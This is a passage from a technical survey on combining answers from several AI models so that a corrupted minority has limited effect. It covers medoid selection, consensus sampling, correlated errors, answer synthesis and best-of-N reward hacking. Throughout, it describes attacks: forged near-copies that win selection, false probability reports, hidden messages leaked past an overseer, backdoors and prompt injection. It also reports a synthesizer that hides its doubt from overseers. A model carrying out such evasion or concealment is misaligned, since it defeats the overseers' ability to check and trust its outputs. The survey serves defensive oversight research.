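Summing the medoid inequality over the honest answers shows that their average distance from $c$ is at most $(h-1)D/(h-f)$, half the earlier bound. An adversary can get almost that far by submitting identical answers. If the honest answers are exactly $D$ apart and the $f$ copies are equally far from each of them, the copies win at any distance below $(h-1)D/(h-f)$. In the code review example, the honest reports were 0.5 apart and the two copies were 0.6 away from them, but the copies would have won at any distance below 1. Since distances there range from 0 to 1, almost any text could win, although selection with a bounded distance never formally breaks down.

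### Why a small distance is weak comfort for text

Even a tight bound limits only the distance, and changing a single word can reverse what a text recommends. For example, three honest reports might each differ from the others in ten words, including the recommendation, which is "reject" in the first report, "refuse" in the second and "decline" in the third. The adversary submits two copies of the first report with "reject" changed to "approve".

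Measured by the number of replaced words, each copy is 1 from the original, 10 from each of the other two honest reports and 0 from the other copy, for a total of 21. The original's total is 10 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 22, and the other two honest reports total 40 each. The medoid is therefore one of the copies, which differs from the original by a single word but recommends the opposite. To carry out this attack, an adversary must see an honest report or guess one closely, which is easier with access to the same model.

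A distance that tracks meaning would help, but its errors would then limit how good the chosen answer can be. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much worse the medoid is than the ideal choice. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Another part depends on how far the model's outputs differ from what people would write, and a third on errors in the similarity measure. More samples reduce neither. The analysis assumes that all samples come from the model, so it covers sampling noise but not an adversary. A fixed share of corrupted samples would act like a worse model, and drawing more samples with the same share corrupted would not remove the effect.

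### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) measures agreement by how likely each model is to produce a given output, rather than by distances between texts. It aims to protect against harmful outputs that no inspection can catch, such as an image that hides a secret message or a long program with a planted vulnerability. An honest model might produce the same output by chance, but far less often than a model corrupted to produce it. If several models would have produced an output about equally often, an adversary controlling one of them has done little to make that output more likely.

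The method needs two kinds of access to each of $k$ models: drawing an output, and computing the probability that the model gives to any output. For a language model, this probability is the product of the probabilities of successive tokens (the pieces of words it generates). The overseer also chooses a number $s$ of models to treat as safe, without having to know which they are, and a limit of $R$ rounds. Each round works as follows:

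1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to $y$ and sort the results from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Return $y$ with probability

$$\alpha(y) = \frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)}.$$

If no output passes within $R$ rounds, the algorithm abstains. The acceptance ratio is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. With $k = 3$ and $s = 2$, an output always passes if all three models give it probability 0.01. If they give it probabilities of 0.00001, 0.00001 and 0.3, it passes about once in 10,000 attempts.

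The proof of the risk bound is short. The probability of drawing $y$ in a given round is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying it by $\alpha(y)$ cancels the denominator, so a round that takes place returns $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y).$$

This is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities, so it can't exceed the average over any set of $s$ models, including the $s$ safest. Summing this bound over a set $U$ of unsafe outputs shows that one round returns an unsafe output with probability at most the average risk of the $s$ safest models. There are at most $R$ rounds, so the total risk is at most $R$ times that average. The argument works for every $U$, so nobody has to define in advance what counts as unsafe.

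Summing the last expression over all outputs gives the probability $Z$ that a round returns an output. The algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$.

### A worked example with one unsafe model

Take three models with $s = 2$ and $R = 10$. Two of them give an unsafe answer with probability 0.001 and the third always does. Returning an answer from a model picked at random, which Kalai and colleagues call the uniform mixture, has a risk of

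$$\frac{0.001 + 0.001 + 1}{3} = 0.334.$$

Consensus sampling has a risk of at most $10 \times 0.001 = 0.01$.

Both methods select an answer rather than synthesize one, since they return an unaltered sample from one of the models. Selection alone gives the overseer an unsafe answer a third of the time. The agreement test lowers that rate because most samples from the unsafe model fail it.

How often the algorithm answers depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap between two models is the smaller of the probabilities they give each output, summed over all outputs. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output. The table assumes that the third model never gives a safe answer and that the two safe models, when they err, give the same unsafe answers with the same probabilities.

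| Overlap of the two safe models | Abstains | Unsafe answers, share of all questions | Unsafe answers, share of answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 0.65% | 1.0% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.95% | 9.5% |

The 1% guarantee holds in every row as a share of all questions, but the last column can be much higher because the guarantee counts abstentions as safe. An overseer who asks again after every abstention ends up with the risk in the last column. Changing $R$ doesn't help. Kalai and colleagues show that $R$ affects how often the algorithm answers, but not which answers it tends to give when it does. They also prove that any rule that never abstains has a worst-case risk factor of at least $1/Z$, which is about 95 in the last row.

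### What the adversary can still do

Kalai and colleagues also bound the information that unsafe models can pass through the algorithm. They show that its output has the same distribution as that of a procedure that draws $R$ samples from the safe models only and then returns one of them or none. The unsafe models affect only which of these $R + 1$ outcomes occurs. That choice carries at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or about 3.5 bits for $R = 10$. The limit applies to each question separately, so an adversary could leak a longer message over many questions.

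A small experiment tested consensus sampling on images with hidden 20-digit credit card numbers. Two sources sampled normally from the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used the same model to encode the number. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 encoded images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with $R = 1$ and on none with $R = 4$. This was an easy case, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and overlapped completely.

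The guarantee also depends on the probabilities being correct. If a corrupted model reports its own probabilities, it can draw an unsafe output that it almost always produces and claim to assign it the same tiny probability as the safe models do, which makes the acceptance ratio 1. The overseer therefore has to compute the probabilities independently, for example by running the models on trusted hardware.

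### When safe models rarely overlap

Low overlap is the main practical obstacle. Two models that usually give the same answer to a yes/no question overlap a lot, but even two good models may give almost no probability to each other's exact wording of a page of free text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of small differences in punctuation habits, which can accumulate over a long answer. A model that continues whatever style the text began with would reduce this effect, but experiments on an earlier copyright-protection method found very little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

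They suggest designing systems for more overlap. Several large models could write short hints for a small, trusted model that produces the final text, or check the text it produces. Another option is to multiply the acceptance ratio by $2^L$, capped at 1. The algorithm then abstains much less often, but the risk bound grows by a factor of $2^L$ and the adversary can leak $L$ more bits.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. It stores each rejected output with its acceptance ratio. If all $R$ rounds fail, it takes the stored outputs with the highest ratios, at most $s$ of them, and returns the one for which the $k - s$ largest model probabilities have the highest sum. The risk bound becomes

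$$R \cdot \mu(U) + (1-Z)^R \cdot \rho(U),$$

where $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the probability that the fallback step returns something unsafe. The second term is negligible if the models overlap well, but then the original algorithm rarely abstains anyway. With an overlap of 0.02, as in the last row of the table, the fallback would answer 90% of questions, and the bound would depend almost entirely on $\rho(U)$.

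In published simulations with a minority of unsafe models, the original algorithm abstained 71.8% of the time, returned an answer from a safe model 20.4% of the time, and returned one from an unsafe model the remaining 7.8%. The successor returned 82.9% from safe models and 17.1% from unsafe ones. When the unsafe models colluded, the share of questions answered by an unsafe model rose from 15.6% to 32.1%.

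Among the answers returned, however, the successor did better. About 28% of the original algorithm's answers came from unsafe models, rising to about 91% under collusion. The successor is therefore an improvement for an overseer who must have an answer from these models every time. If the overseer can ask a person or postpone an action when the algorithm abstains, the original exposes them to fewer answers from unsafe models.

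### When samples fail together

Most of these results take the number of corrupted samples as given. To turn them into a probability, an overseer has to know how failures coincide. If each of five samples is corrupted with probability 0.2, independently of the others, a majority is corrupted with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.2^j\,0.8^{5-j} \approx 0.058.$$

If all five samples fail together, the probability of a corrupted majority is 20%. An adversary who can choose the timing could raise it to 33% by corrupting exactly three samples on a third of the questions and none on the rest. Each sample could still have a 20% corruption rate.

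The benefit of adding samples also depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, going from five samples to fifteen lowers the chance of a corrupted majority from 5.8% to 0.4%. If all the samples fail together, the chance stays at 20%.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that if more than half the models give the correct verdict on a question and keep giving it when someone slightly alters the input, the vote is also correct and stays correct, whatever the other models do. This guarantee doesn't assume that the models are independent, but the overseer has to know that such a majority exists.

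When models make correlated errors, accuracy levels off as more of them vote. At the average correlation that Kohli measured, any number of similar models are worth at most about 2.6 independent votes.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the error that remains. They assume that each model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and that the score combines a factor shared by all the models with noise of its own. For models with accuracy $\alpha$ and correlation $\rho$ between their hidden scores, even the best way of combining infinitely many yes/no answers has an error rate of

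$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and $\rho = 0.5$, the error falls from 20% to about 12% and no further. Their results also affect the choice of contributors. If errors are independent, the most accurate models make the best panel, but if they are correlated, a weaker model that fails on different questions can add more.

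### How correlated the models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, when random guessing would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, when random guessing would give 13%. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a different measure of similarity on 130 models and comparing each only with models from other developers.

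Some of this agreement could come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using other models' wrong answers as the baseline. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still failed together more often than expected by chance.

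Tieman and Markou also tested whether an overseer could find independent models by comparing their writing. Differences in meaning didn't help. Correlated failure, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, was 0.141 for pairs whose answers to open-ended questions were closest in meaning and 0.139 for pairs furthest apart. A measure based on file compression, which detects shared patterns in the order of characters, worked better. Correlated failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The researchers have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models by this measure improves a panel's answers.

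Correlated errors make agreement a poor sign of truth. In the panel that Kohli studied, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right on 99.99%. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models classifying software packages provided about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

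Repeated samples from one model can be worse. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed sets of 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases when prompted to reason step by step. The rate will differ for newer models and easier questions.

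A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a perfect selector would have beaten both. But the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which makes a correct minority hard to identify by counting votes.

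These studies measure honest mistakes, and corruption may be more or less correlated depending on the attack. Kalai and colleagues point out that an adversary who wants to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unsafe behavior) has to plant the same one in more than $k - s$ separate models to defeat consensus sampling. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, often work on many models at once. A malicious instruction in a document that all the contributors read could likewise corrupt the whole pool in one step. If every contributor is the same model, consensus sampling accepts every output, because the contributors all assign the same probability to any given output and the acceptance ratio is always 1.

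## Benchmarks with honest samples

Benchmarks that give selection and synthesis the same pool of candidates can show which method gives better answers when every sample is an honest attempt. An overseer can't learn this from limits on what a corrupted minority can do. Synthesis does better on most of these benchmarks, but its lead depends on the task, the strength of the synthesizer and the quality of the selection rule it is compared with.

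### The same five candidates, selected or merged

Khairi and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons. Their method, Fusion-of-N, gives a synthesizer model the question and all the candidate answers in random order. They prompt it to compare the candidates briefly, then write a new answer that combines their best parts and avoids their weaknesses. The synthesizer was Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model with no special training for this task. They compared Fusion-of-N with best-of-N using Cohere's reward model, which had the top score among openly tested models on a multilingual benchmark for reward models. Both methods received the same five candidates for each question.

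The first test used 498 difficult open-ended prompts in 11 languages. GPT-4o judged whether each final answer was better than one from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Command A also wrote the candidates, synthesis had an average win rate 3.8 percentage points higher than best-of-N. It led in nine languages but trailed by 3.5 points in Chinese and 1 point in Arabic. When the much smaller Aya Expanse 8B wrote the candidates, synthesis led in every language, by about 8 points on average. Part of that larger lead probably came from Command A's own ability, because best-of-N could return only what the smaller model had written.

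Synthesis raised the win rate by about 6 points with two candidates, while best-of-N needed four for a similar gain. Neither method improved much with more than seven.

Another test graded answers against a list of correct ones rather than by a model's opinion. Five models answered geography questions in five languages. Synthesis was right 58.6% of the time, best-of-N 49.8%, and the best single contributor 48.9%. Command A, the synthesizer, was right only 40.5% of the time when it answered alone, the lowest score of the five. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the pooled answers rather than from what the synthesizer already knew.

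### Answers better than every candidate

Unlike selection, synthesis can produce an answer better than any of the candidates. Khairi and colleagues tested this on translations from English into ten languages. They scored all five candidates against a reference translation with an automatic metric to find what a perfect selector would have achieved. Synthesis beat best-of-N in every language, by 11.4 points in Korean. In German, Russian and Chinese it also beat the perfect selector on average, though only by 0.8 points in Chinese. In the other seven languages, returning the best candidate would have been better than synthesis.

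The ten-claim calculation showed how merging can win, since candidates that are wrong in different places can correct one another. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners*, state the corresponding limit on selection as a lemma. Let $a_{h,q}$ be the answer of model $h$ to question $q$, let $g(q)$ be the reference answer, and let $J$ be any judge that picks one model's answer. Then

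$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\text{score}(g(q), a_{J(q),q})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_h \text{score}(g(q), a_{h,q})\Big].$$

On each question, the chosen answer scores no higher than the best sampled answer, so the average score of the chosen answers can't exceed the average score of the best ones. A better judge can't raise this limit, but the limit doesn't apply to a rule that constructs a new answer.

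Construction can help on list questions, where a judge can combine parts of different answers, but yes/no answers have no parts to combine. Suppose the correct answer to a list question is {A, C}, one model answers {A, B} and another answers {B, C}. A judge that picks either list gets one of the two correct items. The union {A, B, C} contains both, along with the wrong item B.

Galat and Rizoiu used this kind of union in BioASQ, an annual contest in answering biomedical questions. They merged lists from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5, grouping synonyms and keeping at most 12 items. On 83 list questions from the 2025 contest, the merged lists contained 65.3% of the correct items on average, against 64.4% for the best single model. But they also contained more wrong items than GPT-5.5's lists. On the F1 score, which penalizes both missing and wrong items, GPT-5.5 alone scored 0.652 and the merged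 lists 0.619. The researchers didn't calculate what a perfect selector would have scored, so the result doesn't show whether the union beat a perfect selector.

The union rule would also be easy to attack. It accepts an item that only one of the three models proposed, unless items with more support have already filled the list. A single corrupted model could therefore add a false item without support from the other two.

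In an earlier test in this study, on the 2025 questions, a model acting as judge chose among the answers of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4. On short factual questions it scored 0.672, but always returning the best single model's answer would have scored 0.678. Galat and Rizoiu recommend this comparison as a quick check on any judge.

### When few or no candidates are correct

Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer give a synthesizer less to combine. Khairi and colleagues tested both methods on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in several languages. Across seven languages, best-of-N averaged 92.3% and synthesis 91.5%, while a perfect selector would have averaged 93.8%. Synthesis led only in German, by a single problem. The researchers suggest that questions with one fixed answer may suit synthesis less well, or that the synthesizer would need special training to compete with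 reward models already trained extensively in mathematics.

Several studies from 2025 tested synthesis further, mostly on harder problems. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues) had a model read three of its own answers and write a better one, a method called generative self-aggregation. *CoT-based Synthesizer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) trained a model to analyze five candidate answers step by step before answering. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues) trained a small synthesizer, AggLM, on sets of eight candidates.

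The fourth study, *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), examines a variation on Mixture-of-Agents, a system in which several different models answer and further models merge their answers, sometimes over several rounds (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*). Li, Lin and colleagues replaced the different models with repeated samples from the strongest one and called the result Self-MoA.

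| Method | Training | Compared with | Result with weak pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative self-aggregation | none | the model picking one of its answers; majority vote | solves a published example with one correct candidate in three |
| CoT-based Synthesizer | Llama 3 8B, on worked examples of correct synthesis | majority vote; best-of-N | solves some problems with no correct candidate |
| AggLM | Qwen3 1.7B, with a reward for each correct final answer | majority vote; best-of-N | gains most over voting when no answer is common |
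| Self-MoA | none | synthesis from several different models | depends strongly on the candidates' average quality |

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. They drew five candidates from Llama 3 8B for each of 500 competition problems, grouped the problems by how many candidates were correct, and counted how many problems each method solved in each group.

| Correct candidates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total solved |
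|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 17 | 37 | 36 | 32 | 40 | 162 |
| Best-of-N, general reward model | 0 | 36 | 35 | 22 | 31 | 40 | 164 |
| Best-of-N, reward model trained for this test | 0 | 36 | 37 | 28 | 30 | 40 | 171 |
| Trained synthesizer | 9 | 33 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 40 | 188 |

With three or more correct candidates, the synthesizer did exactly as well as the vote. With one correct candidate, it solved nearly twice as many problems as the vote, though slightly fewer than the reward models. It also solved nine problems that no selector could have solved, which account for about half of its lead over the better reward model.

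A synthesizer might solve such problems by working them out again. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues make it unlikely that extra mathematical skill explains most of AggLM's gains. When they trained the model that generates the candidates on the same problems as AggLM, its average accuracy on four competitions rose only from 33.0% to 34.5%. AggLM reached 46.5% when given eight candidates from the original model.

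When Zhao and colleagues trained AggLM only on pools with a wrong majority, its accuracy was 41.7%, about the same as without training. It needed examples of both right and wrong majorities to learn when to overrule the majority. This skill helps with honest pools, but it could also let a persuasive corrupted minority determine the answer, which a majority vote would prevent.

Zhao and colleagues also published AggLM's final answer to a geometry problem that all eight candidates got wrong, with excerpts from its reasoning. In the reasoning, the model reaches 510, notes that the candidates gave other answers, and briefly considers switching to 508, which one of them gave. The words "I'm not sure" appear twice. The final answer presents 510 with a clean derivation and mentions neither the doubt nor the disagreement. The answer is correct, but an overseer who read only that text would not learn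 that it contradicted every candidate. The training reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so the model was not rewarded for disclosing the disagreement.

### How much of the possible gain each method captures

Headroom is the gap between an average candidate and the best one in the pool. The results of Zhao and colleagues, averaged over four mathematics competitions, show how much of it each method recovered.

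| Method | Accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 33.0% | 0% |
| Best-of-N, 72-billion-parameter reward model | 37.1% | 19% |
| Synthesis without training | 41.5% | 39% |
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 43% |
| Synthesis with training (AggLM) | 46.5% | 62% |
| Perfect selector | 54.7% | 100% |

Majority vote is also a form of selection, and here it did slightly better than an untrained synthesizer. Synthesis may therefore have beaten best-of-N because the reward model was weak, rather than because selection is weak in general. But an exact vote is rarely possible for open-ended text, so best-of-N is often the realistic alternative.

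The share of headroom recovered also varies widely between tasks. Relative to a single answer, generative self-aggregation with GPT-4o mini recovered about 57% on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, but only 17% on a set of mathematics problems. With Llama 3 8B, it recovered about 10% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Some of the headroom on multiple-choice tests comes from lucky guesses. Four random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 68% of the time, but an aggregator cannot tell which guess is right without knowing the answer.

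### How capable the synthesizer has to be

Writing a merged answer takes more ability than scoring candidates. Khairi and colleagues tried synthesizers with 4, 12, 27 and 111 billion parameters. The smaller models were more useful as judges for best-of-N than as synthesizers, but that advantage disappeared at larger sizes. Going from 27 to 111 billion parameters raised the win rate of synthesis by 5.5 points.

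A weak synthesizer can produce answers that are less accurate than the candidates it merges. Zhang and colleagues had an untrained Llama 3 8B merge uncorrupted candidates from GPT-4o on GSM8K, another set of grade-school mathematics problems. A single GPT-4o answer was right 91.4% of the time and a vote over five answers 92.4%, but the merged answers were right only 87.3% of the time. After training, the same Llama model reached 93.0%.

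Training can therefore make up for a model's small size, at least in mathematics. AggLM, which has 1.7 billion parameters, raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 8B's answers from 57.8% to 68.9%, compared with 65.3% for majority vote. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* also trains a compact model to read a set of samples and give a final answer. These results matter to an overseer who trusts a small model more than the large ones that produce the candidates. However, training is unusually easy in mathematics because a program can check the final answers.

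The synthesizer remains important in systems built on newer models. In *ATLAS* (2026), an orchestrating model collects attempts from Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides when to stop and writes the answer. In experiments that varied the orchestrator, its main contribution was the quality of its synthesis, not its decisions about when to stop. Adding a separate model to write the final answer raised the cost without a clear gain in accuracy.

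### One strong model or several different ones

Honest but weak contributors can also lower the quality of a synthesis. Li, Lin and colleagues merged answers from six different models, and the merged answers won 59.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The win rate was 65.7% when the same synthesizer merged six samples from the strongest of those models. That model won 53.1% by itself, and the other five won between 25.4% and 43.9%.

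The effect was stronger on a test of reasoning about computer code. The best of three models scored 49.5% alone. Ten mixtures of its answers with those of weaker models all scored lower, at 47.0% or less. When the same synthesizer combined six samples from the best model, the result scored 50.8%. Across about 70 mixtures on each of three benchmarks, both the quality and the diversity of the candidates improved the result, but quality had the larger effect.

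Khairi and colleagues reached a different conclusion about diversity. Merged answers from five different models won 65.4% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while best-of-N on the same pool won 61.0%. With five samples from DeepSeek-V3 alone, merging had almost no advantage, winning 59.0% against 58.9% for best-of-N. The two studies used different synthesizers and tasks, but a likely reason for the disagreement is that the five models in the later study were all fairly strong, so their diversity added different knowledge of similar quality without the extra mistakes that make diversity harmful.

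An overseer concerned about corruption may therefore have to accept some loss of quality for a pool that doesn't depend on a single model.

### Tracing merged text to its sources

Khairi and colleagues also examined where the text of a merged answer came from. Their program finds the stretches of characters that the answer shares with each candidate and credits each character to the candidate with the longest match. It marks ties as "multiple" and text without a match as "unmatched". When Command A merged its own samples, 6% to 12% of the text was unmatched in the three languages they examined. When it merged samples from the smaller Aya model, 8% to 16% was unmatched, so Command A mostly reused Aya's text instead of writing its own.

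With five different models in the pool, the merged answers contained text from all of them, including those that best-of-N rarely chose. This is useful if each model supplies information the others lack. It also means that text from a corrupted model may end up in the final answer even when a selector would have rejected that model's whole answer.

Command A supplied the largest share of the text when it was both contributor and synthesizer, but the separate reward model also chose Command A's answers most often. When the researchers removed Command A from the pool, both methods favored DeepSeek-V3. The researchers concluded that the synthesizer didn't favor its own writing, though they found that it slightly preferred candidates that came early in the prompt. Random ordering prevents any one contributor from always benefiting from this preference.

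Matching characters is a poor test of whether the answer preserves the candidates' meaning. If "unsafe" in a candidate becomes "safe" in the merged answer, every character of the new word still has a match. The method can also credit a sentence to one candidate without showing that three others contradicted it, and it may count an accurate paraphrase as unmatched.

A synthesizer that combines the work of several AI agents may need more than their final reports. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* gives its synthesizer tools for inspecting the full records of several parallel runs. In principle, such a synthesizer could detect that an agent claimed to have read a file it never opened.

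### Why win rates say little about honesty

A judge that compares two final answers sees only those answers, not the candidates used to produce them. It can't tell whether a confident statement came from all five candidates, one, or none, or whether the synthesizer left out a disagreement. The Fusion-of-N prompt includes instructions to give relevant and accurate information but none to report where the candidates conflict, so a smooth answer that hides a conflict can follow the instructions and win the comparison.

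Win rates can even rank the same two methods differently depending on the comparison. In Chinese, Command A's merged answers did 3.5 points worse than best-of-N when GPT-4o compared each with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when GPT-4o compared the two methods directly, the merged answers won 55.2% of the time and best-of-N 38.4%, with the rest ties. The same happened in Arabic, by smaller margins. Model judges also tend to prefer longer answers, which is why AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates for length. Tests with known answers avoid these problems, but they reward a correct result whether or not the text reports the pool faithfully.

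None of these comparisons included a deliberately misleading candidate. Khairi and colleagues replaced one contributor, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a 4-billion-parameter version, and the win rate of synthesis fell only from 65.4% to 65.0%. But an adversary, unlike a weak model making ordinary mistakes, can write text specifically to influence the synthesizer, and deceptive agents have seriously harmed Mixture-of-Agents systems.

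The researchers acknowledge that they did not test truly adversarial inputs. They say synthesis may offer even less protection than best-of-N because it might be more open to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). They suggest removing unsafe or very poor candidates before synthesis and adding safety rules to the synthesizer's prompt. Such a filter would work only if it could recognize the corrupted candidates, which may look as good as the honest ones.

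## Experiments with imperfect judges: best-of-N and multi-sample verification

Best-of-N, like any filter, works only as well as its judge can recognize bad candidates. The judge's errors matter even when nobody attacks the system, because honest models sometimes write wrong answers that look good.

### How best-of-N finds a judge's errors

Suppose a share $e$ of a model's samples carries a flaw that the judge always rates above everything else. A pool of $N$ samples contains at least one of them with probability

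$$1-(1-e)^N.$$

For $e = 0.05$, best-of-N returns the flaw 5% of the time with one sample, 19% with four, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64, even though the model's own error rate stays the same. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. A safety filter in front of the judge may not solve it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that safety classifiers are also imperfect, and that searching for the highest reward can amplify their mistakes.

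*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect in terms of ranks. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible answers that the judge scores below a given candidate. For a random sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, but for the highest-scoring of $N$ samples it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. With 64 samples, the winner is among the 1% of answers the judge scores highest almost half the time. Benchmarks for reward models usually average over all answers, so they can miss a defect confined to that top 1%.

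The same density gives the standard measure of how far best-of-N moves away from the base model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This value is exact if no two answers can tie and an upper bound otherwise. It grows slowly, from 1.8 for 16 samples to 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee safety, since even 1.8 allows the flaw above to go from 5% to 56%. A second bound is more useful for rare flaws. The density never exceeds $N$, so best-of-N can't make any output more than $N$ times as likely. With best-of-16, a flaw that occurs in one sample per million will appear in at most 16 answers per million. But an adversary who controls some of the samples can make a flaw common.

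### When more samples make the answer worse

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing against a reward model can raise the predicted reward while lowering the true quality, an effect called overoptimization. Jinnai and colleagues cite another 2023 experiment, in which 25% of the reward model's training labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. Quality fell once $N$ exceeded 16. In Jinnai and colleagues' own test, where the reward model had little training data, quality fell once $N$ exceeded 32.

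Some more recent experiments found much steeper declines. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B and selected among them with an open reward model called OASST. They also tested a fix that penalizes unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, took a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual, and subtracted a multiple of the error from the reward.

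| Test | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the last two tests, the reward model was so weak that ignoring it and returning the least unusual answer worked better than using both scores, even though the network was trained only on GSM8K questions. An adversary could avoid the penalty by writing a false answer in an ordinary style.

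Gui and colleagues explain why some judges cause a decline and others don't. They treat the judge's score as true quality plus an error. An extremely high score can then come from either an excellent answer or a very large error. The more often very large errors occur, the less reliably such a score indicates quality.

| Judge's errors | Quality of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | keeps rising toward the best possible |
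| Laplace distribution (large errors more common) | rises to a plateau |
| Student's t-distribution (very large errors more common still) | eventually falls back to that of a random sample |
| Normal, but with the largest errors on bad answers | can fall below that of a random sample |

You can't tell which row applies from ordinary accuracy figures. In one simulation of the last kind, best-of-N performance declined even though the judge's rank accuracy was 83%.

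On real data, they found the problem in fewer places than the early results suggest. Across 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, the eighth of answers that the reward model scored highest were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. Selecting answers with Starling-7B or InternLM2-7B lowered the share of correct programs by about 17 percentage points compared with taking a single sample. Nemotron-340B lowered it by 7.6 points, so even a very large judge can make results worse. For these six combinations, using a separate set of graded answers to limit $N$ recovered about nine points.

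Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported decline on GSM8K with up to 256 answers and four other reward models, so the fall that Yu and colleagues observed there probably came more from their judge than from the task. Gui and colleagues also warn that a test with $N$ answers can't show that a judge is reliable for larger pools, because scores rarer than one in $N$ hardly ever appear in the test. For the same reason, finding no problem with honest samples is little evidence of how a judge will handle text that an adversary has optimized to score higher than any of them.

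In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that best-of-N achieves an optimal win rate when $N$ is well chosen and the judge rarely misorders pairs of ordinary samples. Too large an $N$ still leads to reward hacking, so they propose a variant whose performance provably doesn't decay as $N$ grows. Both results assume that every candidate comes from the base model, so they don't cover corrupted samples.

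### Repairs that still return one candidate

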